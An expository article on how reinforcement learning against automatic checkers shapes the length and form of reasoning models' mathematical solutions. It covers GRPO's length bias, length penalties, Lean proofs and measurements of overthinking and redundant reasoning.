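# The form of proofs and solutions produced by reinforcement-trained reasoning models

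## What reasoning models produce and how they are trained

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long working text before it answers. Developers train it to do this mainly through reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward. Mathematics suits the method well because a program can check many mathematical answers automatically. The resulting solutions often look unlike the ones people write. Some go through case after case, some repeat an easy calculation several times, and some are computer code that a machine can verify but few mathematicians can comfortably read. Researchers disagree about how fundamental the difference is, partly because "the solution" can mean several things.

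### Training against a checker

A language model continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing. The training that follows has three common forms, which *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book (Verma, 2026), distinguishes by what each teaches. Supervised fine-tuning teaches form by having the model imitate worked examples. Preference tuning teaches taste by scoring the model's responses with a second model that has learned to predict what people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the responses instead.

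*ReSyn* (2026) describes the training loop in general terms. The developers choose a question from a set that a program can check. The model writes several attempts, which differ because each token is drawn at random. The program scores each attempt 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. An update then adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct attempts more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, and the loop repeats with another question. In mathematics, the checker usually compares the final answer with a key or runs a formal proof through a proof-checking program.

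*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one such run in detail. DeepSeek used a prompt template to instruct the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, to put its reasoning inside one pair of markers and its answer inside another. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to the required layout, and did not depend on what the reasoning contained. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and the training algorithm, GRPO, compared each attempt with the others in its group. Each training step used 32 questions, so the run's 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million attempts. Over the run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition in which every answer is a number, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

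DeepSeek deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained. Its researchers argued that a model trained to copy human solutions can do no better than those solutions and is kept from finding "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". Some of the resulting reasoning was unfamiliar, but not all of it was better. R1-Zero's working text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of reasoning. For the later model, R1, the company first trained on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style, and added a reward for staying in one language. This reward made the text easier to read but made the results slightly worse.

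The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes supervised examples followed by reinforcement learning as the dominant recipe for today's reasoning models. A habit in such a model's text may come from the reward, the supervised examples, or the writing in the original training data. R1-Zero makes the cause easier to trace because its training skipped the supervised examples.

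Whatever the training recipe, a checker that tests only the final answer gives the same reward of 1 to a solution built on a neat idea and to one that tries every possibility, as long as both reach the right number.

### Chain of thought, written solution, formal proof

The working text that a model produces before its answer is its *chain of thought*. It records what the model tries, including false starts, checks and changes of plan. OpenAI says its models' chains of thought usually run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem.

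Outsiders mostly cannot read the raw reasoning. OpenAI does not expose it, according to documentation that covers its current model, GPT-6.2 Astra, but users can request a summary and see how many reasoning tokens the model used. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation page for the Claude models, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Users can request a summary written by a different model, but on the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, this is off by default. Google also offers summaries of its Gemini models' "raw thoughts". DeepSeek, by contrast, returns the chain of thought in a separate field alongside the answer, according to its *Thinking Mode* documentation.

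Line-by-line studies of chains of thought therefore have to rely on DeepSeek's models and others that show their reasoning. For OpenAI's models, outsiders can measure how much reasoning took place but cannot read it. A summary is not a good substitute for studying style, because another model wrote it and presumably cut the repetitions and dead ends first.

The *written solution* is the text a model presents to every user after finishing its chain of thought. It may be an answer with a few lines of justification or a full proof in ordinary language. It need not resemble the chain of thought, since a model may generate thousands of tokens on approaches that fail and then write half a page that mentions none of them.

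Much of the evidence on written solutions comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students from around the world. Contestants face six problems over two days, each worth seven points. The problems require proofs, and human graders mark the whole argument, so a correct answer with a gap in the reasoning loses points. The contest is convenient for comparing people and machines because each problem comes with human solutions and a marking scheme. It is harder to use for training because a proof can't be graded against an answer key. To reward proofs automatically, a developer needs either a second model to grade them or proofs written in a form that an ordinary program can check.

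A *formal proof* is written in a computer language with rules so exact that a program can verify each step. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system trained with this kind of checking as its reward. Anyone can rerun the check on a published formal proof and inspect every line, so in one sense it is the most open of the three products, but the argument may still be hard to follow.

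### Lean in a proof of two lines

Most machine-written formal proofs today are in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. Programmers sort objects into *types*, such as "real number" or "list of words". Lean also treats every mathematical statement as a type and every proof of the statement as an object, or *term*, of that type. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) compares a number ρ, which has the type "real number", to a proof *h* that ρ is less than 1, which has the type "ρ < 1". To check a proof, Lean only has to check mechanically that the term has the expected type.

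People seldom write such terms by hand. They write *tactics*, commands that change the current goal until nothing remains to prove. Here is a small theorem, adapted from the Lean tutorial *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*:

```
theorem sandwich (a b : Prop) (ha : a) (hb : b) : a ∧ b ∧ a := by
  apply And.intro ha
  exact And.intro hb ha
```

The opening line assumes two statements, `a` and `b`, together with a proof of each, `ha` and `hb`. The claim is "a and b and a". The rule `And.intro` joins a proof of one statement and a proof of another into a proof of both. The first tactic applies the rule with `ha` as its left half, which leaves the goal "b and a". The second tactic supplies exactly that, and no goals remain. From the two tactics Lean then builds the full derivation, the *proof term*:

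```
fun a b ha hb => ⟨ha, ⟨hb, ha⟩⟩
```

This term is a function that takes the two statements and their proofs and returns the proofs as a nested pair. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks only the term. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, a set of university notes, explains that bugs in the tens of thousands of lines of code around the kernel would not put the result at risk, as long as the term that code produces passes the kernel's check.

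Language models use the same interface to write proofs as human users do. According to *FATE* (2025), a set of algebra test problems, almost all provers built on language models write tactics, which were designed to mirror the patterns of ordinary proofs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the model reads the current state of the proof and proposes a tactic or a term, and the checker shows whether that made progress. *MechMath* (2026) lists `have` among the basic tactics. This tactic, which will come up often below, introduces an intermediate claim that the author proves inside the proof and then uses later.

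The main library of mathematics in Lean is *mathlib*, which a community of volunteers writes and edits. *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026) reports that it contained more than 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in September 2026. An author can cite any of these theorems, much as one would cite a textbook. Because the library is carefully edited, researchers also use it as the standard of good Lean style. The kernel does not enforce that standard, so a proof that spends fifty lines on a fact already in mathlib passes just as well as one that cites the fact by name.

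### One theorem, two proofs

Take the claim that 6 divides *n*³ − *n* for every whole number *n*.

One way to prove it is to check remainders. Any whole number has the form 6*k* + *r*, where the remainder *r* is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Put 6*k* + *r* in place of *n* and multiply out, and every term that contains *k* is a multiple of 6. What is left over is *r*³ − *r*. So it is enough to look at six values:

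| *r* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r*³ − *r* | 0 | 0 | 6 | 24 | 60 | 120 |

All six are multiples of 6, and the proof is finished.

Another way is to factor *n*³ − *n* as (*n* − 1)*n*(*n* + 1), a product of three consecutive whole numbers. At least one of them is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3. Because 2 and 3 have no common factor, 6 divides the product.

Both proofs are complete. An olympiad grader would have no reason to deduct marks from either, and a proof checker would accept a formal version of both. The remainder check can even be the shorter one in Lean, because once the claim is stated in arithmetic modulo 6, the single tactic `decide` checks every case. A short formal proof can therefore be pure casework, so the number of lines is a poor guide to how much of an idea a proof contains.

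The two proofs differ in whether they suggest further results. The factoring proof uses the fact that the numbers are consecutive, which suggests trying four of them. Among four consecutive numbers, two are even, one of those two is a multiple of 4, and at least one of the four is a multiple of 3, so 24 divides the product. More generally, the product of any *k* consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 1 × 2 × … × *k*. Checking remainders could confirm the statement for four numbers with 24 cases and for five with 120, but someone would have to propose it first, and nothing in the argument by remainders suggests it.

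How the solver found the solution, what the solution contains, and what a reader can learn from it are three separate questions. We therefore can't conclude that the remainder check is the machine's proof and the factoring is the human's.

The answers can differ even in this small case. A student might compute a dozen values, notice the multiples of 6, try several rearrangements that lead nowhere, then find the factoring and write down only that. The written proof would be elegant even though the search was long and blind. A mathematician who saw the factoring at once might still write out the six remainders, because a colleague can verify them in seconds. What a reader learns from the proof also depends on the reader's background. Dividing the six values in the table by 6 gives 0, 0, 1, 4, 10, 20. Someone familiar with counting problems may recognise these as the number of ways to choose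 three things from *n* + 1, and so find a pattern in the casework that the proof never used.

Each question needs its own kind of evidence. Experiments on training and studies of chains of thought on easy and hard problems address how a model finds its solutions. Hu and colleagues warn that a model's internal computation can diverge from its chain of thought, so even a fully visible chain is imperfect evidence of the search. To learn what the solutions contain, researchers have analysed formal proofs, compared their numbers of steps, tactics and intermediate claims with those of human proofs, and compared olympiad solutions by models and by people. The evidence on what a reader can learn comes from the judgement of mathematicians who have read AI proofs of open problems and from philosophical accounts of what makes a proof explanatory.

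## Why rewarding correct answers can produce long solutions

A reward for correctness alone does not depend on a solution's length. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, whether it writes 300 tokens or 3,000. Its average reward is 0.6 in both cases, so the reward alone does not push length up or down. Length can still change during training, either because longer attempts succeed more often or because the update rule treats long and short attempts differently. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes.

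Most of the text discussed here is chain of thought. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero gave only the final answer after its reasoning. DeepSeek left proofs out of its 26,000 mathematics training questions. To make the later model, R1, write readable solutions, the company had another model rewrite R1-Zero's reasoning as clean, concise solutions and trained R1 on them. The style of R1's written solutions therefore comes at least partly from those examples. The experiments below mainly concern the chain of thought that comes before the written solution.

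### The length bias in GRPO

GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero, stands for group relative policy optimisation ("policy" is the usual term in reinforcement learning for the model in training). It takes a group of *G* attempts at one question and gives each attempt an *advantage*, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

```
Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards
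```

Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise this quantity, averaged over questions:

```
(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min( wᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(wᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ )
```

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in attempt *i*. The ratio wᵢₜ is the probability of token *t* under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated the attempt. The clip function limits how much the objective can increase as that ratio moves away from 1, which keeps each update small. Every token in an attempt shares the same advantage because the checker grades only the attempt as a whole.

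Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, drew attention to the factor 1/|oᵢ|. Take four attempts with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Dividing by length gives the push on each token (leaving out the factor 1/*G*, which is the same for all four):

| Answer | Tokens | Advantage | Push per token |
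|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 200 | +1 | +0.005 |
| Correct, long | 2,000 | +1 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong, short | 200 | −1 | −0.005 |
| Wrong, long | 2,000 | −1 | −0.0005 |

If training averages the penalty or reward over an answer's tokens, each token of a wrong answer gets only a tenth of the downward push it would get in an answer one-tenth as long. Over many updates, wrong answers therefore tend to grow longer. Among correct answers, the tokens of shorter ones get a stronger upward push, which favours shorter answers. Training therefore pushes a model that fails often towards longer answers more than it does a model that usually succeeds.

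In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) object that this derivation is incomplete, because a longer answer has a larger denominator but also more tokens to add up. In the table, every answer's total is 1 or −1 whatever its length. They reach the same conclusion from the token that ends an answer. The update makes that token more likely at that point if the answer is right and less likely if it is wrong, so after wrong answers the model tends to keep writing. The two arguments are compatible, since the ending token of the short wrong answer in the table is pushed down ten times as hard as that of the long one.

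To test the bias, Liu and colleagues removed the division by length, along with the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, on competition problems with both the original algorithm and their corrected version, Dr. GRPO. Under both, answers at first grew longer as the reward rose. Only the original algorithm kept lengthening them after the reward had begun to level off, and wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter with Dr. GRPO. The bias therefore explains some of the growth but not all of it. Liu and colleagues also found the division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, although PPO's published formula does not contain it. Some early attempts to reproduce R1-Zero used these implementations.

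Two other results suggest that the extra length comes from wrong answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared training on correct answers alone with training on both correct and wrong ones, and reported longer outputs when wrong answers were included. *R²PO* (2026) measured answers to 100 grade-school problems after 100 steps of GRPO. Wrong answers had grown from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while correct ones stayed at 212. That is an increase of only 5% on a small sample, early in training.

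Fatemi and colleagues trained a small model with PPO on four olympiad-level problems that it never solved, so every attempt earned the same reward of −0.5. The answers still grew longer, and as they did, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) fell. Accuracy did not improve, so it cannot explain the growth. Their analysis of PPO explains it by showing that, under the usual settings, the average loss from a wrong answer is roughly inversely proportional to the answer's length.

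GRPO behaved differently on unsolvable problems. When every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are all zero and the rewards have no effect on training. In Fatemi and colleagues' GRPO run, the model's outputs still collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens. They attribute this to a remaining term in the objective, which penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself and is probably smaller for short outputs.

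### How R1-Zero's reasoning grew

R1-Zero's average response lengthened steadily throughout training. DeepSeek interprets this as the model learning to use more thinking time. The model increasingly re-examined its steps and tried alternatives, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. DeepSeek capped each attempt at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, then doubled the cap, and both length and accuracy jumped. An attempt cut off before it gives an answer cannot earn the reward for correctness, so the jump suggests that the lower cap had been stopping some attempts this way.

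The length bias may not have affected this run. The version of the GRPO formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length, and the paper reports no experiment that separates a bias in the update from a real benefit of longer reasoning.

DeepSeek's interpretation warrants caution because the model from which R1-Zero started already showed signs of self-reflection before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues gave that model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, 500 competition problems and found that it produced words such as "wait" and "aha" and offered to check its work. Reinforcement learning made such passages more frequent. R1-Zero's answers that contained self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate than those without it.

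*DeepSeek-R1* also describes a pressure toward shorter answers. PPO usually subtracts a small penalty from the reward at each token for departing from the reference model, so longer answers accumulate a larger penalty. GRPO instead puts the comparison with the reference model directly into the loss. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) counters this pressure in PPO with a bonus for length, and reports longer chains of thought and better reasoning. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), a similar bonus made answers much longer, but accuracy stayed about the same.

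### Whether longer reasoning raises accuracy

The main alternative to the bias explanation is that reasoning grows because hard problems need it. Fatemi and colleagues tested a model of 1.5 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, its correct answers averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519. This comparison does not count against the alternative or show that length does harm, because hard problems tend to produce answers that are both long and wrong.

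*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compares chains of thought that follow the same plan and differ only in how much text they use to carry it out. In ordinary samples from one Qwen3 model, longer chains were more often wrong, with a correlation of −0.25. When the plan was fixed, longer versions were only about half a percentage point less accurate on MATH-500 across the independently trained reasoning models. DeepSeek's released small models were an exception and gained about two points from longer versions. Extra length might still help by giving the model room to try another plan, which this comparison deliberately excludes.

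If longer attempts do succeed more often, GRPO can reinforce them without any bias in favour of wrong answers. *Cliff* (2026) argues that the algorithm lengthens answers when, and only when, correct attempts are longer than incorrect ones. In the simplest case, every token in a group counts equally. Each ordinary token then makes continuing slightly more likely if the attempt is correct and slightly less likely if it is wrong. If two correct attempts have 3,000 and 2,000 tokens and two wrong ones have 1,000 each, the balance is 5,000 to 2,000 in favour of longer answers. If the wrong attempts are the long ones, the balance favours shorter answers. On this account, GRPO amplifies whatever relation between length and correctness the model's attempts already have. Versions of GRPO weight tokens differently, which may be why Liu and colleagues reach a different conclusion.

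The clearest gain from longer reasoning comes from an experiment that removed a bias towards short answers. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips whole attempts instead of single tokens. In their setting, the clipping discarded more material from wrong attempts than from correct ones. Correct attempts therefore dominated the updates, and dividing by length favours the short ones among them. When they trained the same vision-language model with both algorithms under otherwise identical conditions, GRPO lengthened its answers and GSPO shortened them.

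Multiplying each attempt's contribution by its length cancels the division by length. Compared with GSPO, this change raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average answer length from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens and its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 11.8% to 14.7%. For a 30-billion-parameter model, length rose from 6,757 to 11,014 tokens and accuracy from 76.7% to 83.6%. These results fit the view that room for reasoning helps, but they do not isolate its effect, because reweighting the attempts also changes what the model learns from each one.

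Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, come closest to a controlled test. They trained three small models many times with the same data and number of steps, varying only the method and strength of length control. In most cases accuracy rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 when a length penalty held it to about 6,600 tokens, and 19.5% without a penalty, when it used over 12,000. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics tests, two of the three models kept improving up to the greatest lengths tried, including the 4-billion-parameter model, which rose from 13.3% to 21.5%.

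They also found a reason for the decline past the peak. When they sampled each problem many times, the most common answer was right more often as length increased, even where single attempts were getting worse. Longer reasoning brought the model's typical answer closer to the truth but also made individual attempts vary more. A medium length may therefore be best for someone who takes a single answer, while a longer one may be better for someone who takes the most common answer from many attempts.

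Rewarding correct answers does not always make solutions longer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO shrank answers about audio recordings to almost nothing. Liu, Yin and colleagues found that answers shrank when they used GSPO on picture-based questions, but grew when they added mathematics problems that needed more complex reasoning.

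Technical settings can have a similar effect. Nohara and colleagues found in preliminary runs that answers became shorter when the model was trained with many small updates from each large batch of attempts, and longer with a single update per batch. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on a model it deployed in September 2026, describes a system that generates attempts continuously and trains on those that have finished. Short attempts finish first and would dominate the early batches, so the system can discard some of them.

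### Penalties and budgets

Developers can make the reward depend on length, most simply by subtracting an amount for each token. Many methods vary this penalty with the difficulty of the question, so that the model can still write at length where it needs to. One that Nohara and colleagues tested, the adaptive length penalty, multiplies the penalty per token by the share of attempts at the question that succeed. With 16 attempts per question, the penalty per token is 16 times as large on a question the model always solves as on one it solves once. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) also penalizes length more on easier questions, but only as an answer approaches the maximum length.

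Other methods set a target or a limit for length. *CODA* (2026) describes L1, which puts a requested number of tokens in the prompt and subtracts 0.0003 from the reward for every token above or below it, so a solution 1,000 tokens too long or too short loses 0.3. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) gives the model several problems at once with a shared token limit, such as 5,120 tokens for three problems. It has no per-token penalty, but a long solution to the first problem may leave too few tokens to finish the last.

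Training can shorten a model's chain of thought without a rule about length. Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to further train two models distilled from R1 on eight problems that the models could solve some of the time. Their theory predicts that answers should get shorter once correct attempts become common, and they did. Cai, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ENTRA*, instead reward the model for avoiding repetition. Their method sets aside the tokens it estimates to be important and scores how varied the rest are. *SmartThinker* (2026) adjusts the rewarded length during training, because the best length changes as the model improves.

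| Work | Model size and test | Length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatemi and colleagues | 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | 4,842 → 1,965 | 84.2% → 81.0% |
| Fatemi and colleagues | 1.5 billion, AIME 2024 | 12,104 → 6,752 | 32.5% → 30.0% |
| Fatemi and colleagues | 7 billion, MATH-500 | 3,718 → 2,041 | 92.9% → 90.3% |
| Fatemi and colleagues | 7 billion, AIME 2024 | 10,510 → 6,632 | 53.3% → 51.7% |
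| Cai and colleagues | 8 billion, MATH-500 | 34% shorter | 94.6% → 94.8% |
| *SmartThinker* | 1.5 billion, average of four general, mathematics and coding tests | 5,575 → 3,583 | 55.8% → 56.5% |

Cuts in length of a third to a half are common, and they lower scores on these tests by at most about three points. Differences this small deserve little weight. AIME 2024 has 30 questions and Fatemi and colleagues sampled four answers to each, so a drop of 2.5 points is three attempts out of 120. Cai and colleagues used a test on which the model already scored about 95%, so its solutions probably contained more unnecessary text than they would on problems at the edge of its ability.

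On hard problems, cruder length penalties reduce accuracy more than finer ones. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared several ways of applying the penalty. A fixed penalty on every step severely reduced accuracy on tests such as AIME. Spreading a total penalty evenly over the steps avoided most of that loss, and the paper's own method, which varies the penalty from step to step, reached the same average accuracy with 3,486 tokens instead of 4,676.

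Length rewards can also backfire. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that applying them directly sometimes made outputs longer or sent the model into repeating cycles. It also found that length affects accuracy mainly on questions the model solves some of the time, which would explain why a uniform length penalty works poorly. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) tested tasks outside mathematics. With a budget of 512 tokens, a model's reasoning was about half as long as with no length penalty, but it got only 52.9% of paired decision problems right, compared with 61.7%. Without the penalty, however, about a third of the chains of thought failed to finish within the limit of 4,096 tokens.

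All these experiments count tokens and correct answers, and neither measures whether a solution contains an idea. A length penalty applied to the two proofs that 6 divides *n*³ − *n* would favour whichever took fewer tokens, and in Lean that could be the check of six remainders. When a chain of thought shrinks by half, the model may have dropped a repeated calculation or an unsuccessful attempt to find a more general argument. The comparison of chains with the same plan does not settle this, since a plan can consist of going through cases. Someone would have to read the solutions from before and after the penalty and compare their arguments.

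DeepSeek now trains its models to make this trade-off at different effort levels and lets users choose the level. In training DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it put an effort level between 1 and 100 in the prompt and subtracted from the reward a penalty proportional to the number of reasoning tokens, up to a maximum. The penalty per token falls exponentially as the effort level rises. The algorithm compares attempts only with others at the same effort level.

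Raising the effort from 25 to 100 increased the model's average score on eight reasoning-heavy tests from 67.1% to 76.3% and made its output roughly two and a half times as long. Levels between 60 and 80 achieved most of the gain with less than half the tokens of the maximum. The public service offers three settings, "low", "high" and "max", which correspond to levels 50, 75 and 100. The length of this model's reasoning therefore depends partly on the setting the user chooses, and a comparison with another model or a person is hard to interpret unless it states that setting.

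## Redundant reasoning on easy problems

If a length penalty can remove a third of a model's chain of thought and barely change its score, much of the removed text was probably unnecessary. Researchers use the term *overthinking* for reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer. To measure it, they have to decide where the useful reasoning ends, and different choices give very different figures.

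### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

The name comes from Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. They asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, for the sum of 2 and 3. It wrote 13 solutions in 901 tokens, completing the first after 39 tokens. It then split the sum into smaller steps, counted objects, checked by subtraction, and converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals. DeepSeek-R1 used 936 tokens on the same question, counting apples, then fingers, then steps along a number line.

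The same pattern appeared on three sets of real test questions, from primary-school sums to the competition problems of MATH-500. Chen and colleagues counted each stretch of text that states an answer as one solution. Most outputs contained two to four solutions. In more than 92% of the outputs that contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct. Outputs contained more solutions on easier problems. R1 averaged 4.6 on the two easiest levels of MATH-500 and 3.9 on the two hardest, although the hard problems took more tokens overall.

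Chen and colleagues proposed two measures. *Outcome efficiency* is the share of tokens a model has used when it first reaches a correct answer:

```
outcome efficiency = tokens up to the first correct answer / all tokens
```

An output of 900 tokens that first reaches the right answer at token 150 has an *outcome efficiency* of 150/900, or one sixth. An output that never reaches the right answer scores zero. *Process efficiency* is the share of tokens in solutions that use a new method, whether or not those solutions are correct. If the same 900-token output later spends 150 tokens on a second method and the rest on repeats, its process efficiency is 300/900, or one third. The 13 solutions to 2 + 3 used seven methods. Their outcome efficiency was 4.3% and their process efficiency was 35.8%.

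On MATH-500, R1 had an outcome efficiency of 51.0% and a process efficiency of 66.2%. Outcome efficiency reflects accuracy as well as redundancy, so it is a poor way to compare models. Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional model that gives one solution and stops, scored 75.4% on this measure simply because it solved 75.4% of the problems. R1 scored lower even though it solved 96.4% of them.

### How early the answer can be recovered

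A model may be able to answer before it has written an answer down. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, tested this by interrupting it. They divided each chain of thought into steps, cut it after the first step, the second and so on, and made the model answer immediately each time. If the chain has *N* steps and the forced answer is first correct after *k*\* of them, its redundancy is

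```
ρ = 1 − k*/N
```

A chain of 12 steps that yields the right answer after two has a redundancy of 10/12, or five sixths.

Zhai and colleagues sampled three reasoning chains per problem from each of four models, using 60 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 150 from MATH-500. Of the 2,520 chains, they measured the 1,880 that ended correctly. They then repeated the measurement using GPT-4o mini, a model without a reasoning phase, to read the shortened chains and supply the answers.

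| Model that wrote the chain | GSM8K, same model answers | GSM8K, GPT-4o mini answers | MATH-500, same model answers | MATH-500, GPT-4o mini answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 58.1% | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.5% | 59.7% | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67.5% | 34.1% | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.6% | 33.5% | 90.9% | 31.0% |

In six of the eight combinations of model and test, the median chain needed only its first step. The large gaps between the columns suggest that a strong model can solve many of these problems with almost no written reasoning, so it can answer even when the first step contains little of the solution. Zhai and colleagues did not test the models without any reasoning, which would have shown how much the first step contributed.

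Their examples include both kinds of redundancy. One problem asks for *a* + *b* when the domain of log *x*² is *x* < *a* or *x* > *b*. R1's first step established that *x* can be anything except 0, which settles the answer. Another 85 steps rederived it and discussed whether "log" meant base 10. In a problem about seating people around a table, the first of 141 steps only set up the count. The measure counts the other 140 as redundant, although R1 still had to do the counting, either in the text or internally. By contrast, a conversion between number bases needed all 45 of its steps.

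Redundancy was lower on harder problems but remained high. From the easiest level of MATH-500 to the hardest, it fell from 71.5% to 58.9% for R1 and from 94.7% to 84.7% for QwQ-32B. R1 needed an average of 1.6 steps at the easiest level and 19 at the hardest.

Zhai and colleagues also deleted one step at a time. On MATH-500, this changed the answer for only 80 of 8,507 steps. This is weaker evidence of redundancy than it seems, because the later steps usually still contain the answer.

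They attribute the redundancy to rewards that don't depend on length, and support this with a theorem. In their model, a problem needs *K* successful steps. At each point a solver can attempt a step, which succeeds with probability *p*, write something that makes no progress, such as a repeated check, or stop. It receives a reward of 1 if at least *K* attempts have succeeded when it stops. By the theorem, no strategy with a finite average length is optimal, because any strategy that stops leaves some chance that too few attempts succeeded.

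This holds only if the solver cannot tell whether an attempt succeeded. If it can, and *K* = 1 and *p* = ½, then trying until an attempt succeeds always earns the reward and takes two attempts on average, which contradicts the theorem as stated. The proof wrongly treats the number of attempts as independent of their results. Idle steps never affect the reward in this setup, so the setup gives no reason to prefer them. The argument does support a weaker conclusion, that when length is not penalized, a solver that is unsure of its answer gains by trying again, and repeating itself does not reduce its reward.

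### The structure of a long chain

Redundant text can be repeated checks or exploration of other answers. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*. They first gave 14 models questions that a bright middle-school student could solve, including word problems, date arithmetic and factual recall. The Qwen3 models can answer with or without a reasoning phase, and reasoning made their outputs five to twenty times longer.

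Zhang and colleagues describe the gains from reasoning as small, but in their results for the largest model, Qwen3-235B, the gains vary widely by task. On first-grade word problems, reasoning raised accuracy from 97.4% to 100% and response length from 47 words to 320. It raised accuracy from 74.8% to 91.5% on GSM8K, and from 8.7% to 45.4% on the hardest of five levels of date arithmetic. Long reasoning can therefore still improve accuracy on questions that look simple to a person.

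For four of the larger models, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to split each chain into parts that each reach an answer, and to label how each part relates to the one before: it may verify it, correct it, return to an earlier path or try a new method. They then drew each chain as a graph whose points are the different answers the model proposed. When a chain contained at least three, two patterns were common:

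- In the *Explorer* pattern, typical of Qwen3-235B, the right answer could turn up at any stage. The model often went on to other answers and sometimes abandoned a correct one.
- In the *Late Landing* pattern, typical of the other three models, early answers were mostly wrong and the last was usually right. The model then verified that last answer over and over.

Zhang and colleagues therefore define overthinking as beginning when one more part adds less accuracy than a chosen threshold. On the third level of date arithmetic, they placed that point after the eighth part for both models they examined. Stopping there instead of running to the end raised accuracy from 52.9% to 63.3% for Qwen3-235B and from 83.8% to 84.8% for Qwen3-32B, a Late Landing model. They chose the stopping point after seeing the accuracies, so these gains are probably overstated.

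### When further reasoning loses the right answer

Qwen3-235B lost ten points by continuing, which is a different problem from wasted text. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) call overthinking *verbose* if the model reaches the right answer and keeps it, and *harmful* if the model reaches the right answer but ends with a wrong one. They cut each reasoning chain before its first word and at every line break, added a sentence saying that the answer had suddenly become clear, and recorded the model's answer after each cut.

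Most of the tests used five models that reason about pictures, but two text-only models showed the same effect. On AIME 2025, Qwen3 scored 25.0% with no reasoning and 58.3% with its full chains. Stopping each chain at the first cut that gave the right answer would have raised the score to 91.7%. The full chains averaged 373 lines, and the first correct cut came after 30. By this measure, a third of the attempts reached the right answer partway through but ended with a wrong one. The same happened in 22.1% of attempts on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

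These rates are upper estimates, because finding the first correct cut requires the answer key, and a right answer that appears once by luck among hundreds of cuts counts as much as one the model had worked out. With four options, ten independent guesses would include the right one 94% of the time. Answers at neighbouring cuts are far from independent, so luck inflates the rates less than this suggests. Caldarella and colleagues also point out that on the picture tests harmful overthinking was more common in questions without listed options (24%) than in multiple choice (11%), the opposite of what blind guessing would produce. Blind guessing therefore can't explain the rates, though a model can still land on the right answer by chance as it switches between two or three plausible values.

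Another model compared the last correct cut with the final text in 4,842 cases from the picture tests to identify what went wrong. Most of the errors came from misreading the picture or from faulty logic, and calculation errors were never the largest group for any model on any test. In one case, a model correctly answered that krill would decline if gulls disappeared from a food web, then switched to herring, although its explanation implied that herring would increase.

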